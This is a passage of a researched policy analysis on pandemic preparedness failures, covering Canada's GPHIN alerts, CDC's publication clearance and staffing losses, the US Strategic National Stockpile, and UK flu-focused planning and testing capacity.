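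The agency was right in December 2019 that another network had already issued an alert, but its reasoning would be dangerous as a general rule. Several networks monitor the same news so that one will catch what another misses. Bloodworth and colleagues stress that this overlap is a strength and that the false alarms it brings are acceptable. If each network withheld its alert whenever it believed another had issued one, a mistaken belief would be enough to leave a country without a warning.

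### What became of the recommendations

The panel's most important proposal was a Risk Assessment Office to support the Chief Public Health Officer. Each part of the agency assessed threats from the diseases or routes of infection it handled, so a disease of unknown origin could end up with nobody responsible for assessing it. The panel also asked for public health expertise among the network's managers, a new technical adviser and prompt installation of software fixes.

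The agency has carried out several of the 36 recommendations. Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2022), a June briefing for the health minister, records a new technical adviser, software improvements, more staff, better training and a Centre for Integrated Risk Assessment. The note does not go through the recommendations one by one. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, an agency official also told a parliamentary committee that GPHIN should keep serving other countries as well as Canada, as the panel had urged.

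Approving an alert is now simpler. Under the autumn 2020 procedure, the analysts on shift consult the senior epidemiologist and then make a brief spoken case to a director, who decides. The panel thought the network's own manager might be senior enough to make that decision. The 2022 briefing does not include the number of alerts issued under the new procedure, and that number would be the simplest way to tell whether analysts are warning other countries again.

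The new risk assessment centre opened in April 2022 and has since merged into a larger one. It produced 94 weekly threat reports and 14 risk assessments in its first two years, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Corporate Data and Surveillance Modernization Activities* (2025). Staff across the agency told the evaluators that it helped them identify threats sooner. But the C$399.5 million that paid for this and related work covered only the three years to March 2025. The evaluators also found that barriers to sharing health data remained.

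The panel had doubted that GPHIN belonged in an emergency operations branch, because the branch lacked expertise in surveillance. The network appears to have stayed there. Its modernisation falls under the emergency preparedness programme, which the Regulatory, Operations and Emergency Management Branch leads, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Results at a glance*. The agency published its latest evaluation of that programme in June 2025 and has scheduled the next for 2029–30.

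## CDC's slow approval of science and guidance

Around 2018 Canada's managers added a layer of approval to their network's alerts. CDC already required almost everything its scientists published to pass reviews and approvals before release, a process it calls clearance. CDC (2005) sets out the rules, which the agency updated on 18 May 2020, early in the pandemic. They cover journal papers, guidelines, conference abstracts and even letters to the editor.

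### One document's route through clearance

Before a CDC scientist submits a paper on how a new virus spreads, she needs written agreement from every coauthor. Colleagues read the draft, and she and her supervisor check whether it fits CDC's existing recommendations. She may also need a statistician, an editor or an agency lawyer. She then uploads the paper to an online system, where reviewers in her centre mark each of their comments "Required" or "Suggested". The centre's associate director for science approves the result. All this should take 30 calendar days or less.

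If the paper touches on another centre's work, that centre must also approve it, and has ten business days to do so. If it misses the deadline without an extension, the first centre can record that it received no comments and proceed. The agency-wide Office of Science can also review the paper, and it settles disputes. CDC officials must also alert HHS and the White House to important publications, according to Mandavilli's February 2022 New York Times article, *CDC Isn't Publishing Large Portions of the COVID-19 Data It Collects*.

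Approval takes just over six weeks if a paper uses both time limits in full. This is consistent with a memo of 19 December 2019, in which CDC (2019) told outside coauthors to allow four to eight weeks. CDC learned of the Wuhan outbreak 12 days later. Cases that double every six days multiply 25-fold in four weeks.

Those times apply to ordinary papers. The policy requires every centre to have a faster route for emergencies but sets no time limit for it. Under the policy, centres also choose the highest level of review according to a document's visibility, sensitivity, importance, complexity, urgency and effect on other CDC policies. A pandemic document ranks high on all six, and all but urgency are reasons to involve more senior people.

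### What the 2022 review found

In April 2022 CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, ordered a review of the agency. James Macrae, a senior HHS official from outside CDC, interviewed about 120 staff, leaders and outside partners to examine how the agency produces and releases science. Three CDC leaders conducted more than 50 interviews about its structure. One of them, Sherri Berger, had signed the 2020 update of the clearance policy. CDC published the results of both parts that summer in the *CDC Moving Forward Summary Report*.

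| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Many layers of internal review, and comments about wording preferences | Fewer layers and reviewers, some of them from outside CDC; comments on substance only; firm release dates |
| Hiring, performance reviews and promotion too dependent on publications | Credit for emergency deployments and fieldwork |
| Centres working in silos, under supervisory offices that had added reporting layers since 2018 | Move the offices' staff to shared functions; an executive board of up to five senior leaders |
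| Long guidance with so many caveats and footnotes that readers missed the main message | Short documents in plain language, with exceptions in a separate list of questions and answers |
| Emergency posts filled by borrowed staff, often for only 30 to 60 days | A permanent core team, trained reserves who serve six to 12 months, a backup for every key post, and regular drills |

These problems probably made one another worse. A scientist whose promotion depends on papers has a reason to save new results for a paper, and every paper has to go through clearance. A reviewer whose career depends on publications will tend to review an urgent bulletin as if it were a journal manuscript. Borrowed staff who leave after a month can't learn which shortcuts the rules allow.

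The review reports informed opinion, without measuring how long clearance took or counting how many interviewees raised each problem. Its remedy for delays over wording also looks weak, because the 2020 policy already made reviewers separate required changes from suggestions. If reviewers were still holding up documents over wording two years later, their habits and incentives were more to blame than the rules. The proposal to change what CDC rewards therefore seems more promising than the one to streamline clearance.

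### A delayed figure and a fast report

In early February 2022, CDC published its first significant data on how well boosters worked in adults under 65. It left out people aged 18 to 49, who were the least likely to benefit according to its data. The government's outside vaccine advisers had to rely on figures from Israel, which defines severe disease differently. Yet Mandavilli reported that CDC had been collecting hospital data by age and vaccination status for more than a year.

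Kristen Nordlund, a CDC spokesperson, said that the unpublished data were "not yet ready for prime time", that people might misread them, and that they covered only 10 per cent of the population. The last reason is hard to accept, because CDC has tracked influenza with samples of that size for years.

Work on CDC's website added to the delays caused by clearance. Eight states had been sending measurements of the virus in sewage to CDC since late 2020, but CDC did not publish any until February 2022, partly because it was still building the system to display them. The day before the planned launch, staff found a display problem. They updated the website only on Thursdays, so the launch slipped by a week.

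CDC could also move quickly. On 10 July 2021 the Massachusetts health department received reports of COVID-19 cases among visitors to Provincetown, according to *Transmission from vaccinated individuals in a large SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant outbreak*. CDC published a report on the outbreak 20 days later, on 30 July. Its 2022 review puts the gap at about a week, but the state's date is the better starting point. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* covers the field investigations that CDC carried out between 2005 and 2014 at the request of states and other authorities. The median time from the start of an investigation to a report in CDC's weekly bulletin was 196 days, and the shortest was 11. Many of those investigations were not urgent, so the comparison makes CDC's speed in Massachusetts look a little more impressive than it was.

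CDC published the evidence for its new mask guidance after the guidance itself. On 27 July it advised vaccinated people to wear masks indoors again wherever the virus was spreading widely, and CDC (2021) acknowledged that the decision relied partly on unpublished data. For the next three days, critics had little evidence to examine. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said the decision rested solely on an Indian study that had not passed peer review, a claim that Good Morning America (2021) called misleading. The 2022 review also faulted CDC for sometimes publishing the scientific background after the guidance.

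### The case for review layers

The Massachusetts report is also the best argument for caution, because many people concluded from it that the vaccines did not work. Brown, Vostok and colleagues (2021), in *Outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 Infections, Including COVID-19 Vaccine Breakthrough Infections*, counted 469 cases among state residents, of whom 346 (74 per cent) were fully vaccinated.

In the Provincetown outbreak, 74 per cent of cases were in vaccinated people, but the meaning of that figure depends on how many people in the crowd were vaccinated. Across Massachusetts, 69 per cent of eligible residents were. If the crowd matched the state, vaccinated people caught the virus about 1.3 times as often as everyone else. If 90 per cent of the crowd were vaccinated, vaccinated people caught it less than a third as often. Visitors to a summer resort could easily have differed from the state as a whole,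 so the 74 per cent figure alone is weak evidence about the vaccine. On 2 August, Walensky had to explain that the infected people were a small share of those exposed (CNN, 2021).

Nordlund's worry about misreading was therefore reasonable. Scottish officials stopped publishing hospital figures by vaccination status that February for the same reason. CDC also argues that clearance holds its scientists to a high standard, keeps them from presenting personal opinions as the agency's position, and produces comments that many authors find improve their papers. An error by a national agency is hard to retract because hospitals and states will already have acted on it.

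But slow release did not protect the public's trust. The share of Americans who trusted CDC's information on COVID-19 vaccines fell from 73 per cent in December 2020 to 64 per cent in April 2022, and among Republicans it was 41 per cent, according to polling quoted at *Report Launch*, a January 2023 event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Jessica Malaty Rivera, who had volunteered on a project to compile pandemic data, told Mandavilli that withholding data invites more misreading than publishing it with explanations. Other experts said CDC could have prevented the Massachusetts confusion by explaining early on that vaccinated people make up a larger share of cases as more people get vaccinated.

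Macrae's proposals would keep scientific review but remove much of the delay. CDC would release early findings through a separate channel, with a standard warning that they may change, and might attach a confidence rating to each. Review is most useful where an error would do serious harm and a fresh reader could easily spot it. By that standard, CDC put its reviewers in the wrong places. Several levels of staff could comment on a paper's phrasing, but no independent scientist checked the test kit that failed in February 2020.

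### What the review left out

Gary Edson, who ran the non-profit COVID Collaborative, said at the CSIS event that CDC's review was led from inside, whereas outsiders had investigated NASA after its disasters. This is only partly true, because Macrae came from another part of HHS. But he worked for the department that oversees CDC, and that may matter on the subject of political control, which neither half of the review discusses.

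The White House tightened its control over CDC's public messages in late February 2020, after Nancy Messonnier's warning angered President Trump. Amesh Adalja, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Prater (2022), in *The head of the CDC says the agency should be reorganized*, that the agency had been "subservient to the West Wing" under two presidents. He cited a June 2022 video in which President Biden introduced his COVID-19 coordinator as the man "running the CDC for me, basically". Adalja wanted the director, who serves at the pleasure of the president and the HHS Secretary, to have more independence, which cutting review layers inside CDC would not provide.

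Outsiders can't easily tell political control from slow clearance at CDC. Even a scientist whose report is late may not know whether a colleague is questioning minor wording or an official in Washington dislikes the conclusion. Samuel Scarpino of the Rockefeller Foundation told Mandavilli that the steps to publication are often beyond the control of CDC's scientists. But CDC's own habits of writing long guidance and promoting staff by publication count would have slowed it under any president.

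Critics also said that CDC lacks the legal powers and flexible money it needs. This largely repeated the review, whose structural half includes a one-sentence request for mandatory data reporting, simpler contracting and more freedom over hiring and spending. Tom Inglesby, who helped to lead a CSIS working group on the agency, said at the event that CDC's many budget lines were spread across 13 Treasury accounts, and that the fund Congress had created for the start of a crisis held no money for CDC to use. In CSIS's *Building the CDC the Country Needs*, the group concluded that the power to make major changes lies largely with the White House, HHS and Congress.

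Tom Frieden, CDC's director under President Obama, instead attributed the agency's slowness to its staff's lack of experience in state and local health departments. Until about 20 years earlier, he said, almost everyone in a leadership post had worked in one for at least two years. Most current staff had not, and some lacked the speed and practicality that such work teaches. If he is right, hiring people with that experience would improve CDC's guidance more than a new approval procedure would, but the effect would take years.

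### What changed after 2022

Walensky announced her reforms on 17 August 2022. She planned to publish findings before peer review, keep leaders in emergency posts for at least six months, reorganise the communications office and remove some reporting layers, according to *How Rochelle Walensky Plans to 'Reset' CDC*. Bruce Lee, a health policy professor, told Prater that a reorganisation without new money would accomplish little.

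CDC did make some of the structural changes. It set up the readiness office and laboratory centre that it later told the HHS inspector general about. In June 2023, it approved duties for its communications office that include running the protocols for clearing emergency information, so a single office now has that job.

There is little evidence that any of these reforms made CDC faster. The review promised a framework for measuring success, but there appears to be no published comparison of clearance times before and after. CDC's best example is from August 2022, when it posted survey data on how men at high risk of mpox had changed their behaviour before publishing a report the same month. The reforms could not yet have taken effect, so this example, like the Massachusetts report, suggests that the old system could work quickly when leaders wanted a result.

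KFF Health News' *Urgent CDC Data and Analyses on Influenza and Bird Flu Go Missing* reported on a CDC analysis that the agency had not made public. A chart from the analysis showed that in early February 2025, about 7.7 per cent of outpatients at American clinics and hospitals had flu-like symptoms, more than in any of the four earlier seasons on the chart. Hospitals, pharmacies and schools could have used this information to prepare.

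### CDC in 2025 and 2026

That same month the Trump administration dismissed thousands of employees at federal health agencies. Members of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, CDC's two-year training fellowship for outbreak investigators, expected to lose their jobs but kept them, according to ABC News' *Here's the Extent of the Fallout From Trump's HHS Purge* (2025).

The most detailed staffing figures come from a union that opposes the cuts, the American Federation of Government Employees Local 2883. It counted 12,705 civil servants at CDC in March 2025. By May 2026, according to CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*, 3,539 had left and 271 were on paid leave and barred from working. The combined loss was 30 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent across the federal government. The union's figure is plausible, since the Associated Press separately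 put the loss at more than 3,000 people, over a quarter of the workforce.

Formal layoffs account for only 843 of the 3,810 workers CDC has lost. The rest left in other ways, including retirement and resignation, so CDC did not choose which skills it lost. At least 18 of the 135 divisions the union tracks, and 79 of 556 branches, have no staff, according to 95.5 WSB's *CDC worker union releases data revealing decline in staffing* (2026).

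Some CDC programmes are short of staff rather than money. Congress still funds about 50 that have few or no people to run them, according to a union count reported in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). Staff call them "zombie" programmes. One is the smoking and health office, which has a budget of $246 million. Further budget cuts would do the most harm to programmes that still have staff. HHS responded that CDC "continues to deliver on its critical public health responsibilities".

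The cuts weaken CDC's emergency response even though most of the programmes named in the reports deal with chronic disease, injury or maternal health. CDC staffs an emergency by borrowing people from the rest of the agency, as the 2022 review described. An epidemiologist who normally studies smoking can trace contacts or analyse data in an epidemic. Each empty division leaves fewer people to borrow, and the staff who remain have less time to spare. The permanent response team that Macrae recommended would therefore matter more now than it did in 2022.

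The leadership has been unstable too. CDC had a series of temporary directors until Erica Schwartz, a physician who had served in the Coast Guard and the Public Health Service, took over in August 2026. By then the front office had filled with political appointees who had little or no training in medicine or public health, according to *New CDC director acknowledges agency problems in first large staff meeting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The HHS Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had disbanded an expert advisory committee and chosen its replacement himself. Schwartz told staff that she would disagree with Kennedy when necessary, but never in public. That may preserve her influence, but it will make it hard for outsiders to tell when politics has shaped CDC's advice. WFSU's *CDC deputy director resigns as the agency faces mounting criticism* (2026) reported that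 her deputy, Jennifer Shuford, resigned in October, four months after President Trump appointed her to help steady the agency.

CDC has faced outbreaks in this condition. WBUR's *Inside a diminished CDC as it confronts Ebola* (2026) reports that an Ebola outbreak in Africa exposed the agency's weakness. By October 2026, the United States had also passed 4,000 measles cases. Neither fact shows how much better a fully staffed CDC would have done, and no auditor has yet published an answer.

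CDC hired 95 people between January and July 2026. At that pace it would need more than 20 years to replace the workers it has lost, even if nobody else left. Its leaders told staff in October that a hiring plan was nearly ready, but staff had heard similar messages since March, according to *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* (Heckman, 2026).

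## The US stockpile that was not refilled

Losses from a stockpile are easier to measure than the capability CDC loses with each employee who leaves, because supplies can be counted. The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal reserve of medicines and equipment for emergencies. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, it issued 85 million N95 masks, which fit closely and filter out airborne particles, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*. GAO reported in October 2022 that the stockpile held 12.6 million N95 masks in December 2019.

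### What it holds and who ran it

Congress first paid for a stockpile in late 1998, with $51 million for medicines and vaccines against a chemical or biological attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it widened the mission to cover any public health emergency. The stockpile now holds antibiotics, antidotes, vaccines, ventilators and protective equipment for states and cities whose own supplies have run out.

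CDC ran the stockpile until 1 October 2018, apart from a period under the Department of Homeland Security between 2002 and 2004. HHS then moved it to its own preparedness office, ASPR. ASPR staff told auditors they had never seen a plan for absorbing the stockpile, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023). In early 2020 the stockpile's staff were still switching between CDC's and ASPR's computer systems, and they had to take time away from the response to explain to ASPR how they allocated supplies.

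Stockpile staff efficiently shipped what they had. Between 11 and 24 March 2020 they sent out 90 per cent of the stock that was useful against COVID-19, including about 12 million N95s. By then the states had asked for millions of items that the stockpile did not have.

### The masks

In 2006 Congress paid for 104 million N95s in case of an influenza pandemic, according to Bloomberg News, as quoted by The Daily Wire. H1N1 arrived three years later and used up most of them. A federally backed task force and the industry's trade association both urged the government to replace 100 million masks. The association's president, Charles Johnson, said nobody followed the advice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*.

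Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration refilled the stockpile. GAO found no purchase of protective equipment above $1 million in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. Most of the protective equipment in the stockpile when COVID-19 arrived dated from the H1N1 response, so it was about ten years old.

### How a stock runs down

The stockpile has an annual budget. Its managers first pay for storage, staff and security, which have taken about a third of spending in recent years. They then replace whatever has expired. An anthrax vaccine lasts four years and a smallpox antiviral pill seven. The FDA can extend some expiry dates after testing, but that only postpones the purchase.

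New products raise the stockpile's costs. Another HHS office, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines against rare threats. It often buys the first batch, and the stockpile must then store the product and replace it when it expires. HHS estimated that the stockpile would need $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2022 to maintain its inventory and take on BARDA's products. Congress provided $845 million, though that was the largest regular appropriation in a decade.

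Managers therefore have to leave something out. HHS spent $4.8 billion on goods for the stockpile from 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of that went to anthrax and smallpox products, and about $6 million went to protective equipment. This made some sense, because the US government is the main customer for these anthrax and smallpox products and manufacturers may close production lines if its orders stop, whereas hospitals buy masks every day. Greg Burel, the stockpile's former director, told a Senate committee that the government's expert advisers had recommended leaving out goods the market could supply. That works for an attack on one city, because the rest of the country can send its masks there, but not for a pandemic, when every hospital needs the same masks at the same time.

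When HHS decides not to buy masks, the decision causes no visible harm that year, and the officials who made it may have left by the time the masks are needed. ASPR told GAO that it had never estimated the full cost of meeting the recommended quantities, so Congress could not know what closing the gap would cost.

In most years since 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration requested, so it does not bear all the blame for the shortage. The requests were already too low, because while CDC ran the stockpile, officials could not ask for more without taking money from other CDC programmes.

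### An illustrative example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an agency has a flat budget B for masks and for newer products that must be paid for first. If the newer products cost C a year, each mask costs p and masks last L years, the stock settles at

(B − C) × L / p

Suppose the agency's annual budget B is $20 million, the price p of a mask is $1 and its shelf life L is five years. With no newer products, the agency buys 20 million masks a year and keeps 100 million in stock. In year 1 it adds a vaccine that costs $10 million a year to maintain, and in year 6 it adds a second.

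| Year | Cost of newer products | Masks bought | Masks that expire | Masks in stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 20 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| 1 | $10 million | 10 million | 20 million | 90 million |
| 5 | $10 million | 10 million | 20 million | 50 million |
| 6 | $20 million | 0 | 10 million | 40 million |
| 10 | $20 million | 0 | 10 million | 0 |

The hypothetical stock disappears in ten years, although nobody cuts the budget or decides to get rid of the masks. The real N95s left the warehouses all at once in 2009, but the same arithmetic helps explain why they were never replaced.

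Selling masks to hospitals before they expire and using the proceeds to buy new ones would slow the decline. ASPR officials told GAO that the law does not let the stockpile do this, and they have asked Congress to change it.

### The cheap ventilator

HHS did try to buy ventilators. In September 2014 BARDA agreed to pay a subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips $13.8 million to develop a cheap, portable machine that people with little medical training could use, according to ProPublica's *Congress Is Investigating Whether a Ventilator Company Is Gouging the US*. The contract also set a price of $3,280 each for 10,000 machines, which would have increased the stockpile's December 2019 total of 19,000 by about half.

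Philips was originally due to deliver the ventilators in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *House Democrats say Trump administration overpaid for Philips ventilators by $500M*. HHS and Philips modified the contract ten times. FDA cleared the machine in 2019, and HHS ordered 10,000 ventilators that September for delivery by September 2022, according to a letter from the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2020). According to Fierce Biotech, the 2022 deadline was set in March 2020. GAO's figures support the subcommittee's date for the order, since HHS committed about $33 million to ventilators between 2015 and 2019, and 10,000 machines at $3,280 each cost $32.8 million.

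On 21 January 2020 a Philips official emailed HHS offering to ship ventilators faster. HHS did not respond until March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS overpaid $500M for ventilators, House oversight panel says*. In April HHS ordered about 43,000 ventilators of another Philips model at $15,000 each. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2020) described the two models as functionally identical and said that HHS had accepted the company's first offer for the April order.

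The estimate that HHS overpaid by up to $500 million is probably too high. It matches the difference between the two prices, which is the right measure only if Philips would have sold four times as many machines during a worldwide shortage at a price agreed in 2014. Some American buyers paid as little as $9,327 for the newer model. Compared with that price, HHS overpaid by about $240 million, still more than seven times the cost of the whole original order.

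### Missed reviews

Experts from several agencies used to review the stockpile every year and recommend purchases for three years ahead. ASPR began reorganising the group in 2017, and it did not meet from 2018 to 2020. Nobody at ASPR had the job of finishing the reviews, so managers kept using the 2016 review.

The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that officials could not accurately identify what the stockpile needed without newer reviews. The missing reviews were a bad sign, but they probably did not cause the mask shortage. The first of them would have guided purchases from October 2019, too late to add much stock by February 2020. The completed reviews had also focused mainly on anthrax, smallpox, chemical weapons and influenza, and most of the recommended quantities were the same in 2015 and 2021.

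The Department of Homeland Security had similar trouble with its own pandemic supplies. It kept 16 million surgical masks with little idea of how many it would need. It also had 4,184 bottles of expired hand sanitiser, some more than four years out of date, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Homeland Security's pandemic stockpile a mess* (2014).

### Crimson Contagion

HHS rehearsed a pandemic five months before one reached the United States. From 13 to 16 August 2019 it ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists in China caught a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and carried it home, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The exercise started at the point 47 days after that case, when forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

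HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the gaps that participants found, and most of them reappeared within months.

| Gap found in August 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead but could not direct or pay other departments | On 19 March the White House put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge, which disrupted the stockpile's links with the states |
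| HHS would need more than $10 billion at once and did not have it | Emergency money for developing vaccines and treatments came only in March |
| American factories could not make enough masks, needles or syringes, and other countries would keep theirs | Hospitals bought protective equipment from paint shops and beauty salons |
| States did not know how to request supplies, and their requests often went unanswered | States sent the same information to both HHS and FEMA, and some deliveries arrived when nobody was there to receive them |

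The exercise assumed that the pandemic would be influenza, as did a British exercise in 2016. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, American planners expected doctors to recognise pandemic flu by its symptoms, so they did not plan for diagnostic tests. The exercise therefore revealed little about the testing failure that did most to hide the virus's spread from the government in February 2020.

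HHS had a draft of its findings by October 2019, the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019). Robert Kadlec, who ran ASPR, dated his covering message 9 December, 22 days before CDC learned of the outbreak in Wuhan. The final version is dated January 2020. The inspector general's office concluded that agencies did not have enough time to correct the problems the exercise had found.

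That is true of building factories, but the main finding was not new. Federal reviews of the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had already stressed the need to make protective equipment in the United States. Other remedies were quicker. Lurie argues that by the first weeks of January HHS should have seen that it had too few masks, started to conserve them and signed emergency contracts for more. Officials who had just watched a simulated mask shortage were unusually well placed to do this.

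### Could any stockpile have been big enough?

ASPR officials told GAO that the stockpile was never meant to supply the whole country through a long emergency, and its size is consistent with that. During the pandemic, officials set a goal of 300 million N95s as a 90-day supply, or about 3.3 million a day. At that rate, the stock of December 2019 would have lasted less than four days. If HHS had also replaced the 85 million issued in 2009, the stock would have lasted about a month.

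Spare manufacturing capacity matters more than a stockpile in a pandemic that lasts for years, because a factory keeps producing after a warehouse is empty. But factories take time to increase production, and Lurie sees a stock of masks as a bridge until they do. On that view, a country needs enough masks to cover its daily use for as long as its factories take to catch up. At 3.3 million masks a day, a 30-day wait requires about 100 million masks, roughly what the stockpile bought in 2006, and a 60-day wait requires about 200 million.

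A refilled stockpile would therefore have been enough only if factories had responded within a month, which they did not do in 2020. It would still have protected many hospital workers during the first wave. Lurie cites an estimate that 3,600 American health care workers died, and she blames the lack of protective equipment for some of the infections.

Spare manufacturing capacity decays, as a stockpile does. An idle factory line has no customers in quiet years, so someone must keep paying for it. Some of this capacity was lost when the contract for a high-speed mask line was cancelled. After 2020 ASPR set up a permanent office to invest in American production. ASPR's authority to pay for building factories came with the COVID-19 money and was due to end with it, so ASPR asked Congress to renew that authority.

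### The stockpile in 2025 and 2026

Emergency money refilled the warehouses. GAO compared the stock before the pandemic with the stock in February 2022 and with the 90-day goals.

| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | 90-day goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 masks | 12.6 million | 626 million | 300 million |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 412 million | 400 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
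| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 million | 79 million | 265 million |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 |

The N95 figure may overstate what remained for the next emergency, because in January 2022 the government began giving 400 million N95s to the public.

ASPR has also repaired some of the planning. It restarted the expert group in February 2022, and by May 2023 it had sent Congress the overdue strategy, budget and review. States waited longer for clear instructions. In May 2024 GAO found that during COVID-19 and mpox, states had not known how, or from whom, to request supplies, the same confusion that Crimson Contagion had exposed. In July 2025, almost six years after that exercise, HHS issued a document setting out ASPR's and CDC's roles, and GAO closed its recommendation.

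The larger stock is expensive to keep. ASPR expected to pay $111 million a year to store, maintain and repair the ventilators alone, equal to 13 per cent of the stockpile's regular appropriation for 2022. Many N95s have a shelf life of about five years, so those bought in 2020 and 2021 would expire in 2025 and 2026. HHS treats many of the stockpile's quantities as sensitive, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is replacing the N95s.

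## The United Kingdom's plan for a different pandemic

British officials, like the Americans who designed Crimson Contagion, planned and rehearsed for influenza. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United Kingdom second in the world, behind the United States. More than 230,000 people in the UK have since died of COVID-19, according to ADPH (2026), which represents local directors of public health.

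Heather Hallett, a retired appeal judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with full legal powers. It has ten modules. For the first, on preparedness, it obtained more than 200 witness statements and called 68 witnesses. In her *Module 1 report* (2024), Hallett acknowledges that expert commissions like those in Sweden and Norway may be quicker and cheaper, but most of them cannot force anyone to give evidence. The Inquiry did not publish its report on testing until November 2026, more than six years after the events.

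### Planning for influenza

Hallett concluded that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that a new influenza virus would spread too fast to stop, and that officials could adapt the plan to another disease, such as SARS.

For influenza, this pessimism was reasonable. People usually fall ill about two days after catching flu, and about five days after catching the original strain of COVID-19. Suppose a patient infects a friend on the day her symptoms begin, and health workers reach the friend two days later. If the disease is flu, the friend is probably already ill and infecting others. If it is COVID-19, the friend is probably not yet infectious, so isolation can still prevent further infections. In its 2019 guidance on pandemic influenza, WHO advised against contact tracing for much the same reason.

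In its 2017 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning across government, estimated that an influenza pandemic could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It expected an emerging infectious disease to make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Planners therefore had a scenario for a disease they could not stop and one for a disease that would stay small, but none for a new disease that would spread across the country unless the government slowed it.

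UK planners bought what a country needs to endure an epidemic: antiviral drugs, advance contracts for a vaccine, and protective equipment suited to flu, but no gowns. They did not build a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand in an emergency. Such a system looks like a waste of money if spread is inevitable.

Nobody knows whether a better plan would have contained COVID-19, because infected people often pass it on before they have symptoms. Hallett's criticism applies either way. She found that ministers received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options, that they did not challenge the advice they were given, and that "groupthink" weakened that advice. Ministers had no opportunity to weigh the cost of a testing system against the likelihood of needing one.

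### Exercise Cygnus

The government rehearsed its plan in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from the health department, 12 other departments, the National Health Service (NHS), eight local emergency planning groups and six prisons. In the scenario, a new influenza strain had arrived from Thailand and was in its seventh week in Britain. It was expected to infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths.

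Public Health England (PHE), the agency responsible for controlling infectious disease, concluded in its *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) that the country's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. Organisations had separate plans that did not fit together, and they could not quickly add staff and beds in social care. Officials also needed powers to relax some laws in an emergency and knew little about how the public would react. PHE listed 22 detailed lessons.

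The government set up a board to act on the exercise's 22 lessons. Its work included drafting emergency legislation, which gave officials a head start on the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But in late 2018 the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet for about a year. In April 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, said in a radio interview that officials had assured him they had done everything the exercise recommended. By June the government had completed eight of the 22 lessons, according to evidence the Inquiry heard in 2023. Outsiders could not check Hancock's claim when he made it, because the government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper obtained a copy.

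Carrying out all 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus would not have produced more tests. The exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, as Crimson Contagion did, so participants never had to find early cases or trace contacts. Its findings on social care were more relevant, since COVID-19 killed thousands of care home residents in spring 2020.

A smaller exercise in February 2016, Exercise Alice, came closer to the real problem because officials worked through an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS. One resulting action was to develop a MERS antibody test, with a plan for scaling up capacity, as lawyers for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry showed in May 2025. This would have made someone work out which laboratories, suppliers and staff could expand testing for an unfamiliar virus, though it would not have given the country a diagnostic test for COVID-19. Hallett lists the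 failure to learn from exercises among the main flaws in the UK's preparations.

### A working test and too few laboratories

PHE had a reliable test in January 2020 and began sending it to 12 laboratories around the UK in February, while American laboratories were reporting faults in CDC's kit. But the UK was short of laboratory capacity. In 2019 the NHS and PHE together could run only about 1,000 diagnostic tests a day, according to a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

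Other evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) shows how capacity grew in March. The last two columns show how much infections would have multiplied over the same days if they doubled every three or every six days.

| Date (2020) | Tests possible per day | Growth in capacity since 8 March | Infections, doubling every 3 days | Infections, doubling every 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 2,100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
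| 15 March | About 5,000 | 2.4 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 27 March | 10,949 | 5.2 | 81 | 9 |

Capacity doubled about every eight days, more slowly than the virus on any published estimate. The last row overstates the gap somewhat, because the national lockdown began on 23 March and the spread of the virus was slowing by then. Even so, laboratories starting from such a small base could not have caught up at that rate.

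On 12 March the government moved from its "contain" phase to its "delay" phase. It told anyone with certain symptoms to stay at home for seven days, and it stopped testing most people outside hospital. That day Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people in the UK were infected, when about 590 cases had been confirmed. Many more people had coughs from other causes and would have needed a test to know they didn't have the virus.

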